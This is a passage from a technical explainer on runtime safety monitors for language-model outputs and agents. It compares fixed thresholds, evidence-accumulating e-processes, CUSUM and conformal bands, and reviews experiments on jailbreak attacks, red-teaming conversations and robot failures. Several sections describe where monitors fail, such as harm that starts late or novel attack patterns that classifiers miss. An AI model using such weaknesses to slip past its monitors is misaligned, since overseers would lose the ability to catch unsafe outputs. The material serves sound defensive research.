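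With a fixed threshold, cutting the tolerance tenfold increased the wait from 6.9 to 27 steps. The same cut added only 2 steps when the monitor accumulated evidence.

The jump past the level also makes Ville's rule stricter than necessary. In this model, only about 4% of safe outputs ever reach a level of 10, though the tolerance is 10%. A developer who has safe calibration outputs can instead record the highest M in each and set the level by CRC or UCB. If that level gives a false alarm rate of exactly 10%, the mean wait is about 2.3 steps. With 100 safe outputs, moving from CRC to the stricter UCB guarantee adds about half a step when the monitor accumulates evidence, compared with 2.4 steps for the fixed threshold.

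Sadhuka and colleagues use a property of the likelihood ratio called *log-optimality*. In unsafe outputs, no other e-process has a higher average logarithm at the time of stopping. This leads to a lower limit on the delay. If a rule raises its alarm when some other e-process M′ reaches 1/ε, then

ln(1/ε) ≤ E[ln M′_τ] ≤ E[ln M_τ] = D × E[τ]

so its mean wait is at least ln(1/ε)/D as well. The idea goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed tests of this kind in the 1940s. Wald's version also has a lower level, at which the test stops and accepts the safe explanation. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, for independent observations and given error rates, no other test needs fewer observations on average.

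### Harm that begins midway

The formula assumes that an unsafe output looks unsafe from its first step. If the harm starts later, the harmless steps count as evidence of safety, which the harmful steps must outweigh before the monitor can raise an alarm. In the model, each harmless step lowers ln M by 1.125 on average. After ten of them the total is about −11, and the monitor needs roughly 12 harmful steps, instead of 2, to reach ln 10.

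The usual remedy is to stop the total from falling below zero. If g_t is the evidence from step t, the monitor tracks

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + g_t)

and raises an alarm when W_t reaches a fixed level. This is the *CUSUM* rule, which engineers have long used to detect when a production process goes wrong. In 1971 Gary Lorden studied rules that allow on average one false alarm every γ steps, the kind of limit Itkin set for hallucinations. Lorden proved that for large γ, no such rule can keep its worst-case mean delay much below ln γ / D, and that CUSUM comes close to this limit.

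To limit false alarms per output instead, at a rate of ε for outputs with T steps, γ has to be about T/ε, and the delay after onset becomes

ln(T/ε) / D

An e-process can reach the same delay with a false-alarm guarantee for the whole output. It averages T likelihood ratios, one for each step at which the harm might begin, and each ratio equals 1 before its starting step. The ratio for the actual starting step has a weight of 1/T, so it must grow to T/ε to trigger the alarm by itself.

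The table compares mean waits in the model at a tolerance of 10%. The last two columns leave out the extra step or so that overshoot adds.

| Steps in each output | Fixed threshold | Evidence, harm from the first step | Evidence, onset unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 26 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 2,000 | 115 | 2.0 | 8.8 |

When the onset is unknown, detection takes longer in longer outputs, but each tenfold increase in length adds only two steps. Accumulating evidence therefore helps most with long agent runs, where a fixed threshold has to be very strict.

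### Learning the ratio from data

In practice nobody knows the two distributions, and a wrong model of the safe one can break the guarantee. Suppose each output in the model has the same score at every step, but the developer assumes the steps are independent and counts the same evidence again each time. For a safe output with a score of 1.0, the accumulated evidence then grows by 0.375 per step and sets off an alarm at step 7. Over 20 steps, about 20% of safe outputs would set off an alarm, twice the tolerance. If the developer modeled the dependence correctly, the steps after the first would add no evidence, and accumulation would have no advantage. The gains in the table assume independent steps, so they are close to the best case.

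A wrong model of unsafe outputs is less harmful because it only delays alarms or prevents them. The false-alarm limit still holds, since the factor averages 1 on safe outputs whatever distribution the developer puts in the numerator.

Sadhuka and colleagues designed their method, e-valuator, for a learned and therefore imperfect ratio. It treats successful agent runs as safe and works as follows:

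1. Split the labeled calibration runs at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, record the share of successful runs.
3. For each step t, take the runs in this half that lasted at least t steps. Train a classifier, in their case a logistic regression, to predict success from the first t scores.
4. Turn each prediction into a likelihood ratio by dividing the predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of failure.
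5. In the second half, keep only the successful runs. Compute the ratio after every step and record the highest value in each run.
6. Set the alarm level from these highest values with the exact binomial rule. For 100 successful runs and ε = δ = 10%, this is the sixth-largest value.
7. In use, raise an alarm at the first step where the ratio exceeds the level.

Step 4 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose 57% of runs succeed, so the overall odds of failure are 43 to 57, or about 0.75. If the classifier gives a run a 10% chance of success after three steps, the odds of failure are 9 to 1, and the ratio is 9/0.75, or about 12. Because each classifier takes the whole history of scores as input, it can learn how neighboring scores depend on each other instead of assuming they are independent. For very late steps, which few runs reach, the method reuses the last classifier it could train.

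Steps 5 and 6 replace Ville's level of 1/ε with one measured on successful runs. As with any calibrated score, the high-probability guarantee then holds even if the classifiers are poor, as long as they are fixed before the second half is used.

Sadhuka and colleagues also tried the learned ratio with a version of Ville's level that is replaced at the final step by a lower, randomly drawn one. The false alarm rate exceeded the target on four of six datasets, and they attribute this to errors in the learned ratio.

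The split leaves fewer runs for setting the level. With 200 safe outputs and ε = δ = 10%, a fixed threshold can flag 14 of them, which gives a mean false alarm rate of 7.5%. If half are used for training, the rule can flag only 5 of the remaining 100, and the mean rate is 5.9%. If the classifiers learn the ratio accurately, the fixed threshold would still be much slower in the 20-step model, with a mean wait of 8.2 steps against 2.8 for the rule that accumulates evidence.

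Training the classifiers also requires labeled unsafe outputs, which a fixed threshold doesn't need. A company whose chatbot rarely produces anything unsafe may have too few of these outputs, or only examples that its own testers wrote. If a new kind of attack produces a pattern of scores different from those in the training examples, the classifiers may miss it even when a fixed threshold would have caught it.

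Evidence doesn't always build up steadily either. In Sadhuka and colleagues' plots of the ratios for their mathematics runs, many alarms came right after the agent's first action. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, more alarms came later in the run.

### Thresholds that vary with time

Even when an agent behaves safely, its scores may be steady during early steps, such as routine file reading, and vary more during later edits and commands. A fixed threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms in the later steps, so it is needlessly hard to cross in the early ones.

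A *functional conformal band* follows the usual course of safe outputs. With danger scores, where high means suspicious, the threshold at step t is

ζ_t = μ_t + h σ_t

Here μ_t is the average score of safe outputs at step t and σ_t describes how widely they spread around it. The multiplier h is the same for all steps. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, used such a band to detect failing robots. They computed μ_t and σ_t from 30% of the successful calibration runs, after extending shorter runs to a common length by repeating the last score. For σ_t they took the largest deviation from the average at that step, leaving out the most unusual runs. For each run in the other 70%, they found its largest standardized deviation,

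R = max over t of (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t

and set h at the (1 − ε) quantile of these values.

A run crosses the band at some step exactly when its R is at least h. R is therefore used in the same way as the lowest score for a fixed threshold, so a developer can choose h by CRC or the exact binomial rule, and all the earlier sample-size formulas apply. The two groups of runs must be separate, for the same reason that e-valuator splits its data.

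A modified version of the model shows how the band redistributes the tolerance. In this version, the safe scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first ten steps and 1 in the last ten, and harm raises the score by 1.5 in either half. Both rules have a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Rule | Threshold, steps 1–10 | Chance of catching a harmful step | Threshold, steps 11–20 | Chance of catching a harmful step |
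|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 2.31 | 5% | 2.31 | 21% |
| Band | 1.28 | 67% | 2.56 | 14% |

With the fixed threshold, almost all false alarms occur in the second half. The band splits them equally between the two halves, so it detects early harm much sooner than the fixed threshold does and late harm slightly later.

The guarantee holds for any profile of μ_t and σ_t that the developer fixes before looking at the runs that determine h, even if they aren't the true average and spread. The developer can therefore use more of the tolerance at the steps where a delay would do the most harm. For the agent that sends its first email at step 6, an attack has to be stopped by step 5 to prevent that email. In the original 20-step model, a fixed threshold with a 10% false alarm rate stops 54% of attacks by then. A monitor that uses its whole tolerance on the first five steps stops 83%, but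 it cannot raise any alarm afterwards.

A simpler method sets a separate alarm threshold at each step, using a quantile of the safe scores at that step. This loses the false-alarm guarantee for whole outputs because false alarms from different steps add up, as they do with any per-check limit.

### Evidence from robots

Most experiments with such bands described here use robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A false alarm is an alarm during a run in which the robot completes its task.

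Park and colleagues compared a band with a constant calibrated threshold on the same failure scores, from robots performing ten household tasks in a simulator called LIBERO. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, and averaged the results over tolerances of 15%, 20% and 25%. With one model, OpenVLA, the choice of rule made almost no difference, and balanced accuracy on tasks the detector had trained on was 85% under both. With another model, π0, balanced accuracy was 73% under the constant threshold and 89% under the band. The reported accuracies imply that the band raised the share of π0's failures caught from a little over half to about four fifths, with false alarms in fewer than a tenth of successful runs under either rule. A band can therefore improve detection substantially at the same nominal tolerance,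 but only if the scores of successful runs vary over time in a way that a constant threshold handles badly.

They also varied the tolerance from 1% to 100% and plotted detection time against balanced accuracy. Stricter tolerances gave later alarms, as they do for fixed thresholds. At tolerances of 15% to 25%, alarms for detected failures came before the failure began, on average by 2% to 8% of the run's length. A language model, GPT-5.2, marked the start of each failure from the full video. Four researchers checked a sample of its marks and agreed with 91% of them.

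The strict end of such a curve has little statistical support. Park and colleagues set aside 35 calibration runs in simulation and 12 on a real robot, so at most about 24 simulated runs and 8 robot runs were available for h. With 24 runs, CRC cannot support a tolerance below 4%. With 8 runs, it can support 15% but not 10%. The high-probability guarantee with δ = 10% would need 15 runs even for a tolerance of 15%.

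*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied bands to longer tasks, including household chores that averaged more than 8,000 simulation steps. It used the tolerance that gave the best balanced accuracy, which was 2% for its main detector on LIBERO. CRC requires at least 49 successful runs for a 2% tolerance, but the LIBERO calibration split had about 42 runs, including failed ones. The tolerance here is a tuning setting, and users should not read it as a limit on false alarms.

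Separate quantiles and bands produced very different alarm times in the *ReAP* tests (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026). The results are averages over five tolerances from 5% to 25%, so the average target was 15%. The table gives alarm time as a fraction of the run's length, counting a missed failure as 1. The false alarm and detection rates follow from the paper's reported accuracy and timing figures.

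| Robot model | Threshold | False alarms | Failures caught | Mean alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Separate quantiles | 70% | 94% | 0.15 |
| OpenVLA | Band | 21% | 70% | 0.45 |
| π0 | Separate quantiles | 28% | 86% | 0.32 |
| π0 | Band | 3% | 71% | 0.47 |

The separate quantiles raised alarms in 70% of successful OpenVLA runs, more than four times the average target, so their early alarms don't show that they would be faster at an equal false alarm rate. The band also exceeded the target for OpenVLA. Liu and colleagues used plain quantiles without the small correction that CRC makes, and they note that their band has no finite-sample guarantee.

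The full monitor combines two detectors, one that scores the current camera image and one that predicts the result of the next movement. It raises an alarm if either score crosses its own band. Each band allows false alarms up to the full tolerance, so the combined false alarm rate can reach twice the tolerance. In one OpenVLA test with a tolerance of 15% per detector, the monitor flagged 62 of 75 failed runs and 21 of 75 successful ones, a false alarm rate of 28%. Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm reduced this to 41 failed runs and 6 successful ones. Across all five tolerances, the mean alarm time was 0.33 when either detector was enough and 0.53 when both were required. A fair comparison of speed would need both rules calibrated to the same overall false alarm rate.

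*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) also requires two signals to agree before raising an alarm, but it first sums each signal over a sliding window of recent steps. The window is a compromise between using only the latest score and using the whole history, and it keeps a long harmless start from masking later problems. When Liu and colleagues tested this method on OpenVLA, its false alarm rate was only about 7%, but its mean alarm time was 0.81.

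### Applying varying thresholds to language models

The e-valuator method for language-model agents in effect uses a threshold that varies by step. It fits a separate classifier for each step, so a constant threshold on the ratio corresponds to different thresholds on the raw score. A score of 0.4 might trigger an alarm at step 2 but not at step 8.

A developer could also put a band directly on a language model's verifier scores, but would have to decide which steps of different outputs to compare. Liu and colleagues found that alignment mattered even for robot runs of the same task, which go through similar phases. For OpenVLA, matching runs by relative progress gave a mean alarm time of 0.45, while matching them by step number gave 0.69 and slightly more false alarms. Because the length of a new run isn't known in advance, they estimated its progress from the average length of successful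 calibration runs.

That estimate would be much worse for a chatbot whose answers range from 20 to 2,000 tokens. At late steps, the average and spread would come from a handful of long safe calibration outputs and the repeated last scores of short ones. Matching by type of action, such as an agent's first file edit or first outgoing message, may work better because the monitor can recognize these events as they happen.

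## Measured detection delays in language-model monitors

Two groups have compared fixed thresholds with e-valuator, a method that accumulates evidence, on language-model outputs. Schirmer and colleagues found that a fixed threshold raised the alarm sooner, but Sadhuka and colleagues, who developed e-valuator, found the opposite. Both groups used problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, so the choice of task alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

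### Four tests of a fixed threshold

Schirmer and colleagues tested four monitors. Two used a fixed threshold, one set by CRC and the other by the UCB rule. The other two were versions of e-valuator. The PAC version sets its alarm level from calibration runs with a high-probability guarantee, and the "anytime" version uses Ville's level of 1/ε. In each test, all four received the same verifier scores and calibration set.

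| Test | Outputs | Verifier | Unsafe means |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Step-by-step solutions, 90% correct | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, after each step | Wrong final answer |
| MATH, Mistral-7B | Step-by-step solutions, 26% correct | The same | Wrong final answer |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | Conversations with people trying to provoke harmful replies | Llama Guard, after each turn | Successful attack |
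| FineHarm | Single responses | Qwen2.5-1.5B trained to detect harm, after each token | Harmful response |

They ran the mathematics tests ten times at a range of tolerances. CRC, UCB and the PAC version of e-valuator kept false alarms within their guarantees, but the anytime version raised too many false alarms on Mistral's solutions at tolerances of 5% and 10%. Sadhuka and colleagues saw the same failure at small tolerances when they applied the anytime version to chess games, which often last more than 50 moves. They attributed it to errors in the learned ratio.

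The paper plots power and delay as curves and gives few values in its text. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate values for CRC and e-valuator at a tolerance of 20%, but doesn't specify which version of e-valuator. The table gives delays as fractions of the output's length. The last column is calculated from the two before it and counts each missed output as a delay of 1.

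| Test | Monitor | Unsafe outputs caught | Mean delay, caught only | Mean delay, all unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | CRC | 80% | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| | e-valuator | 80% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | CRC | 75% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| | e-valuator | 76% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Red Teaming | CRC | 32% | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| | e-valuator | 54% | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| FineHarm | CRC | 99.5% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
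| | e-valuator | 99.5% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

These values don't fully match the paper's description. Schirmer and colleagues write that CRC and UCB flag wrong solutions after about half the sequence, while the article's figure for CRC is 35% to 40%. The difference may arise because they are summarizing all tolerances, and alarms come later at the stricter ones. They also write that fixed thresholds raised alarms earlier on FineHarm, where the article reports a tie. The table is accurate enough to show large differences, but a gap of a few points could be a reading error.

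The largest difference in delay is on the red-teaming conversations, where CRC's alarms came on average 26% of the way through the conversation and e-valuator's came at 55%. But e-valuator caught 22 more attacks in every hundred. Counting each missed attack as an alarm at the end of the conversation makes the two monitors' average delays level. The first average leaves out the attacks that e-valuator stopped and CRC missed, while the second obscures the fact that CRC's alarms, when they came, left more of the conversation to prevent.

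The extra catches probably don't account for the whole difference in the caught-only average. If e-valuator caught every attack that CRC caught, just as early, its additional catches would need an average delay of 0.97, so nearly all of them would have come at the final turn. More likely, e-valuator was also slower on some attacks that both monitors caught.

On the mathematics problems, the two monitors caught almost the same share of wrong solutions, but CRC was earlier by 5 points on Mistral's solutions and 9 points on Haiku's. Misses cannot explain this gap, which remains in the last column.

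### The gap between CRC and UCB

Schirmer and colleagues found that CRC caught more wrong solutions than UCB but raised its alarms only slightly earlier. They don't report the calibration set's size or δ, so we can't calculate how large the gap should have been. With a tolerance of 20% and δ = 10%, CRC would flag 39 of 200 safe calibration outputs and have a mean false alarm rate of 19.9%. UCB with their Hoeffding–Bentkus bound would flag 29 and have a mean rate of 14.9%. In the 20-step model used earlier, with unsafe steps averaging 1.5 standard deviations above safe ones, these rates give mean waits of 4.7 and 5.5 steps, so the stronger guarantee would add less than one step.

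The measured gap probably also understates the difference, because CRC's average includes late alarms on some hard cases that UCB misses.

The gap would be larger at a tolerance of 1%, where a few hundred safe outputs are barely enough for UCB to set a threshold.

### The same monitors with a weaker signal

A process reward model requires a second model to process every step. Schirmer and colleagues tested whether a developer could avoid this extra computation by using probabilities that the generating model has already calculated. On Mistral's solutions, they used the token log-probabilities described earlier. They also tried measures that use the whole distribution over possible next tokens, such as self-certainty, which worked about as well.

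They ran all four monitors on this signal at tolerances from 5% to 50%. Every monitor had substantially lower power than with the reward model. Power differed much more between the two signals than between the alarm rules on either mathematics test.

Converting these results to AUROC, a measure of ranking quality, makes the signals easier to compare with others. This rough conversion assumes that scores for safe and unsafe outputs follow bell-shaped distributions with equal spread. At a false alarm rate of 30%, the reward model's power of 90% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.90, and the log-probabilities' power of 50% to about 0.64. Llama Guard's power of 32% at a false alarm rate of 20% on the red-teaming conversations would correspond to about 0.60.

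Schirmer and colleagues suggest running further checks only after an alarm, so a developer could monitor every output with a signal that needs little compute and run a more compute-intensive verifier only on flagged outputs. This would save a limited amount of compute, because the verifier can't catch errors that the first signal doesn't flag. If the log-probability threshold had a 30% false alarm rate, about half of the wrong solutions would never reach the reward model. The first signal would need a much looser threshold, and the developer would have to calibrate the two stages together.

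### The e-valuator experiments

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six sets of problems. For Aviary and OctoTools, agents that call tools such as search, Claude Haiku 3.5 gave a probability of success after each tool call. For Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step, a pretrained process reward model supplied the score.

| Problems | Agent | Verifier | Verifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
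| MedQA (medicine) | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.70 |
| MATH | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process reward model | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA (general questions) | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.65 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process reward model | 0.62 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process reward model | 0.59 |

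The most important baseline here is the "PAC verifier", a fixed threshold on the raw scores with a high-probability guarantee. It is the UCB rule with the exact binomial bound.

On MATH, at a tolerance of 30%, e-valuator took 5.5 steps on average to reject a failing solution, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. It was also faster than the fixed threshold on every other dataset except AIME. But the HotpotQA comparison described earlier was uneven, because the fixed threshold used much less of its tolerance than e-valuator did.

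An earlier version of the paper also compared the two ways of setting e-valuator's level on HotpotQA. At a tolerance of 50%, the PAC version caught 81% of failed runs with a false alarm rate of 48%, and the anytime version caught 62% with a false alarm rate of 21%. The anytime version uses Ville's level, which allows for runs of any length and so is especially conservative when runs are short. On MedQA, where runs averaged 2.4 steps compared with 4.7 on HotpotQA, the anytime version raised false alarms in only 4.5% of successful runs at the same tolerance.

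Sadhuka and colleagues also measured how much computing an alarm saves, which avoids averaging only over caught runs. Stopping a failing run saves tokens, missing one saves nothing, and stopping a successful run loses a correct answer. On MATH, the agent solved 58% of problems without a monitor. With e-valuator, it solved 50% and used 81% of the tokens. With monitors based on the raw or recalibrated scores, it needed more than 95% of the tokens to reach the same accuracy. Neither of those two monitors used a threshold calibrated to a false alarm target, so the test doesn't settle the dispute with Schirmer and colleagues.

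### Why the two papers disagree

The papers differ in how they measure delay, which verifiers they use and how strictly they calibrate each monitor. Only some of these differences can explain the opposite results on MATH.

Schirmer and colleagues average delay over caught outputs only. Sadhuka and colleagues report an average number of steps for failed runs but don't say how they count runs that never trigger an alarm. If they count those runs at full length, higher power shortens the average, which favors e-valuator. But they may leave those runs out, because they justify e-valuator's longer average on AIME by pointing to its better power, which makes more sense if the average excludes misses.

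The papers also measure delay in different units, one as a fraction of each output's length and the other in steps. This can change which monitor looks faster. Suppose one failed solution has 4 steps and another has 20. Monitor A raises its alarms at steps 1 and 16, and monitor B at steps 3 and 10. A's mean delay is shorter as a fraction of length (0.53 against 0.63), but B's is shorter in steps (6.5 against 8.5). The different units may have reversed the order on MATH, but that is a guess, which anyone with both sets of alarm times could check.

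In the e-valuator paper, the choice of δ can't easily explain why e-valuator beat the fixed threshold, because both methods used the same binomial rule and e-valuator set its level with only half of the calibration data.

The monitors in the other paper differed in strictness. The figures in the next table are for 200 safe calibration outputs, a tolerance of 20% and, except where noted, δ = 10%.

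| Monitor | Safe outputs that set the level | Flagged | Mean false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC | 200 | 39 | 19.9% |
| UCB, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 200 | 29 | 14.9% |
| e-valuator, PAC version | 100 | 14 | 14.9% |
| e-valuator, default split of the tolerance | 100 | 9 | 9.9% |

The last row uses the split described earlier, with a tolerance of 18% and a δ of 2%. This is the default in the software package that Sadhuka and colleagues released, but Schirmer and colleagues don't say whether they kept it. Either way, CRC has an advantage over e-valuator because it gives a weaker guarantee and can flag more safe outputs. If UCB and e-valuator both used δ = 10%, the comparison between them is roughly fair, and UCB was still earlier. Calibration may therefore explain part of CRC's lead, but it explains UCB's lead only if e-valuator ran with the stricter default.

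Ties among written probabilities probably contributed to the HotpotQA result. They can't explain the MATH result, because the reward models in both papers returned fine-grained scores.

Tied scores can prevent a monitor from raising any alarms, as well as delay them. One version of PrefixGuard, the agent monitor described at the start, sorts unfinished runs into a limited number of risk states. Huang and colleagues calibrated it for a false alarm rate of 10%, and in 25 of 48 trials it raised no alarm on any test run. Successful calibration runs had reached the highest-risk state so often that no permitted threshold could trigger an alarm there. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, a version that distinguished more finely between runs caught 84% of failures with 8.8% false alarms. An earlier calculation hid part of the problem by overstating both false alarms and detections. It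 compared scores at a lower numerical precision, which rounded away the tiny margin meant to keep tied safe runs below the alarm threshold.

Sadhuka and colleagues' reward model had an AUROC of 0.69 on MATH, while the other paper's reward model performed like a verifier with an AUROC of about 0.90 on Mistral's solutions. The comparison is loose because the 0.69 averages over individual steps, and the lowest score in a whole solution may separate correct from incorrect solutions better than a typical step's score does. Still, the gap is large, and accumulating evidence should help most when single scores are weak.

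In the 20-step model, a stronger verifier could make the fixed threshold faster than accumulated evidence. Accumulated evidence was much faster when scores were weaker and harm began at the first step. If unsafe steps instead score 3 standard deviations above safe ones but begin only at step 11, as when a solution goes wrong halfway through, the fixed threshold reacts about 1.5 steps after the mistake. A plain likelihood ratio needs about ten steps to cancel the evidence from the earlier safe steps, so it usually raises no alarm before the solution ends. The learned ratio in e-valuator should do better, because its classifiers can give more weight to recent scores.

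The results of Schirmer and colleagues partly fit this explanation. E-valuator caught many more attacks than the fixed threshold with the weak verifier on the red-teaming conversations, but about the same share as the threshold with the strong verifiers on MATH and FineHarm. However, this pattern comes from a few datasets that also differ in other ways.

The number of failed examples may also matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 10% of its solutions wrong, so e-valuator's classifiers had few wrong solutions to learn from. In the experiments by Sadhuka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than 40% wrong. The fixed threshold's advantage was larger for Haiku than for Mistral, which got 74% wrong, as expected if a shortage of failures made the learned ratio worse.

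Verifier strength seems the most plausible main cause, with the different delay measures adding to it, but nobody has tested this directly. Both groups have released their code. Running both alarm rules on the same scores, at equal false alarm rates and with both ways of averaging, would show which differences matter.

### Verifiers trained on unfinished text

A verifier that learned from complete responses may do poorly when it sees only the first few sentences. Li and colleagues measured this on FineHarm, their dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses. They trained ordinary classifiers to judge whole responses, applied them after every token, and compared them with their streaming content monitor, which learns from labels for each token and for the whole response. The false alarm rates below follow from the share of harmless responses that each model classified correctly.

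| Model size | Classifier, whole response | Same classifier, after every token | Streaming monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.2% false alarms, 94.5% caught | 12.4%, 90.6% | 3.9%, 95.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9%, 98.3% | 20.8%, 98.7% | 2.1%, 98.0% |
| 7 billion | 6.7%, 92.3% | 36.8%, 98.4% | 2.3%, 97.2% |

The ordinary classifiers mostly kept their ability to catch harm but raised many more false alarms, and the largest model was the worst. A developer who calibrated such a classifier to a 2% tolerance would have to lower the threshold a long way, which would delay its alarms. The streaming monitor had almost no such problem. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%.

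These alarms come early partly because harmful words make up about a third of the words in FineHarm's harmful responses and are spread evenly from beginning to end. A response that stays harmless for several paragraphs before a single dangerous instruction would be a harder test. The labels are also approximate, because a language model marked the harmful sentences and a simple rule then labeled every noun, verb, adjective or similar word in them as harmful.

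The streaming monitor stops a response once k tokens have crossed its threshold. Li and colleagues chose the k that best balanced precision and recall on validation data. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but cut the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%. To give this rule the same guarantees as a simple threshold, a developer can record the kth-lowest token score in each safe calibration output instead of the lowest. This works because at least k tokens score below the threshold λ exactly when the kth-lowest score is below λ.

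The FineHarm results also suggest that a strict false-alarm limit delays the alarm only a little when the verifier is good. Li and colleagues' monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, with false alarms on 2% to 4% of harmless ones. At a tolerance of 20%, CRC with a verifier of the same type stopped harmful responses after about 14%. The comparison is approximate because the two experiments used different stopping rules and perhaps different model sizes.

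In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to predict harm before much of it appears. Their monitor estimates the probability that a response will turn out unsafe if the model continues from its current state. To create training targets, they stopped a model after a few tokens, generated 16 continuations and recorded the share that a judge model classified as unsafe. The monitor learns to predict that share from the prompt and the model's probabilities for the 50 most likely candidates at each token so far.

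They then tested monitors that could intervene after only ten tokens. They used six attack methods to try to make Qwen3-8B answer harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench collections. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Monitor | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Li and colleagues' streaming monitor | 5.0% | 4.3% |
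| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.8% | 0.7% |

A deadline of ten tokens is a more useful measure than an average delay because it counts every attack, including those the monitor misses. But each monitor's threshold was chosen to maximize F1, which combines precision and recall, on a separate validation set. The attack test doesn't include the false alarm rate at those thresholds, so some monitors may look better only because they raise alarms more readily. ProbGuard's lead is evidence that early detection is possible, but that lead might not hold at a guaranteed false alarm rate of 1%.

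Part of the evidence may also come from the prompt, which ProbGuard reads along with the response. Its prediction error fell only slightly as the visible part of the response grew from 5 tokens to 20. Training the same system on the chosen tokens alone, without the extra probabilities, raised its Brier score, a measure of squared error, from 0.0141 to 0.0159 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.0227 to 0.0286 for a Llama model. A developer who can see only the text may therefore still get much of the benefit.

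### What the experiments have not varied

No published study appears to vary the calibration set size n, the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ together and report the resulting delay. Schirmer and colleagues vary the tolerance. Sadhuka and colleagues vary the tolerance and the calibration set size in one appendix, but they report false alarms and power, not delay. They also tie δ to the tolerance, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The closest robot study, by Park and colleagues, varies the tolerance but not the number of calibration runs, and it doesn't use a δ.

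Such a study would need little computing once the verifier has scored a large set of labeled outputs. A researcher could repeatedly draw n safe outputs, set λ for each combination of ε and δ, and record what share of the unsafe outputs the monitor catches by each step. Sadhuka and colleagues report that, given the verifier scores, each of their experiments finishes in under a minute on an ordinary laptop. Most of the effort would go into labeling enough safe outputs to test small tolerances. Checking a threshold meant for a 0.1% false alarm rate takes tens of thousands of safe outputs not used in calibration, since 10,000 would produce only about ten false alarms.

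## Guaranteeing detection instead of few false alarms

In the 20-step model, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% misses 47% of unsafe outputs, and its calibration would not reveal this. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) points out that controlling false positives does not bound the share of unsafe examples that get through. A developer who mainly fears missed attacks can apply the tolerance to missed detections instead. A stricter guarantee then raises λ, so alarms come earlier and more often, and safe users get more false alarms.

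### The rules for missed detections

A monitor misses an unsafe output when the output's lowest score is at or above λ. Raising λ can only reduce the number of misses, so many thresholds may pass, and the developer picks the smallest because it interrupts the fewest safe outputs. Schirmer and colleagues give both calibration rules for this case. If n is now the number of unsafe calibration outputs and k is the number the monitor misses, the conditions look the same as before:

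CRC: (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

UCB, exact binomial: P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ k) ≤ δ

The developer finds the largest k that satisfies the chosen condition, takes each unsafe output's lowest score, and sets λ just above the (k + 1)th-largest of these scores.

With 100 unsafe outputs and ε = δ = 10%, CRC again allows nine errors and the exact UCB rule allows five. Suppose that when the outputs' lowest scores are ranked from largest to smallest, the tenth is 0.38 and the sixth is 0.57. CRC sets λ just above 0.38, which stops the phishing conversation at turn 4 and does not interrupt the staff training conversation. The UCB rule sets λ just above 0.57, which stops the phishing conversation at turn 3 but also interrupts the training conversation.

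In the 20-step model, lowering the miss rate means more false alarms for safe users. Higher danger scores are more suspicious, and unsafe steps again score 1.5 standard deviations above safe ones on average.

| Missed detection rate | Mean wait, steps | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 6% |
| 1% | 4.9 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 34% |

The false alarm rate depends heavily on the verifier. At a miss rate of 1%, it is 50% if the danger scores of unsafe steps average 1 standard deviation above those of safe steps, and about 0.1% if they average 3 standard deviations above.

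When the calibration set is too small for the tolerance, a monitor that must limit false alarms never raises an alarm, while one that must limit misses sets λ above every possible score and stops every output at its first step.

### The test on mathematics problems

Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on the MATH solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B. The missed detection rate stayed within the tolerance, but the false alarm rate was high when the tolerance was small. This rate was higher for Haiku than for Mistral, which they link to Haiku's larger share of correct solutions.

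The false alarm rate is calculated over correct solutions only, so that share can't be the direct cause, but it could matter through the calibration set. Out of 500 problems, Haiku would get about 50 wrong and Mistral about 370. At ε = 5% and δ = 10%, the exact UCB rule allows no misses among 50 wrong solutions and 12 among 370, so the average miss rates are 2.0% and 3.5%. Haiku's threshold would therefore be stricter than Mistral's at the same tolerance. With CRC the difference is smaller, 3.9% against 4.9%. Haiku's mistakes may also be harder to spot, since CRC caught a slightly smaller share of them in the earlier false-alarm test.

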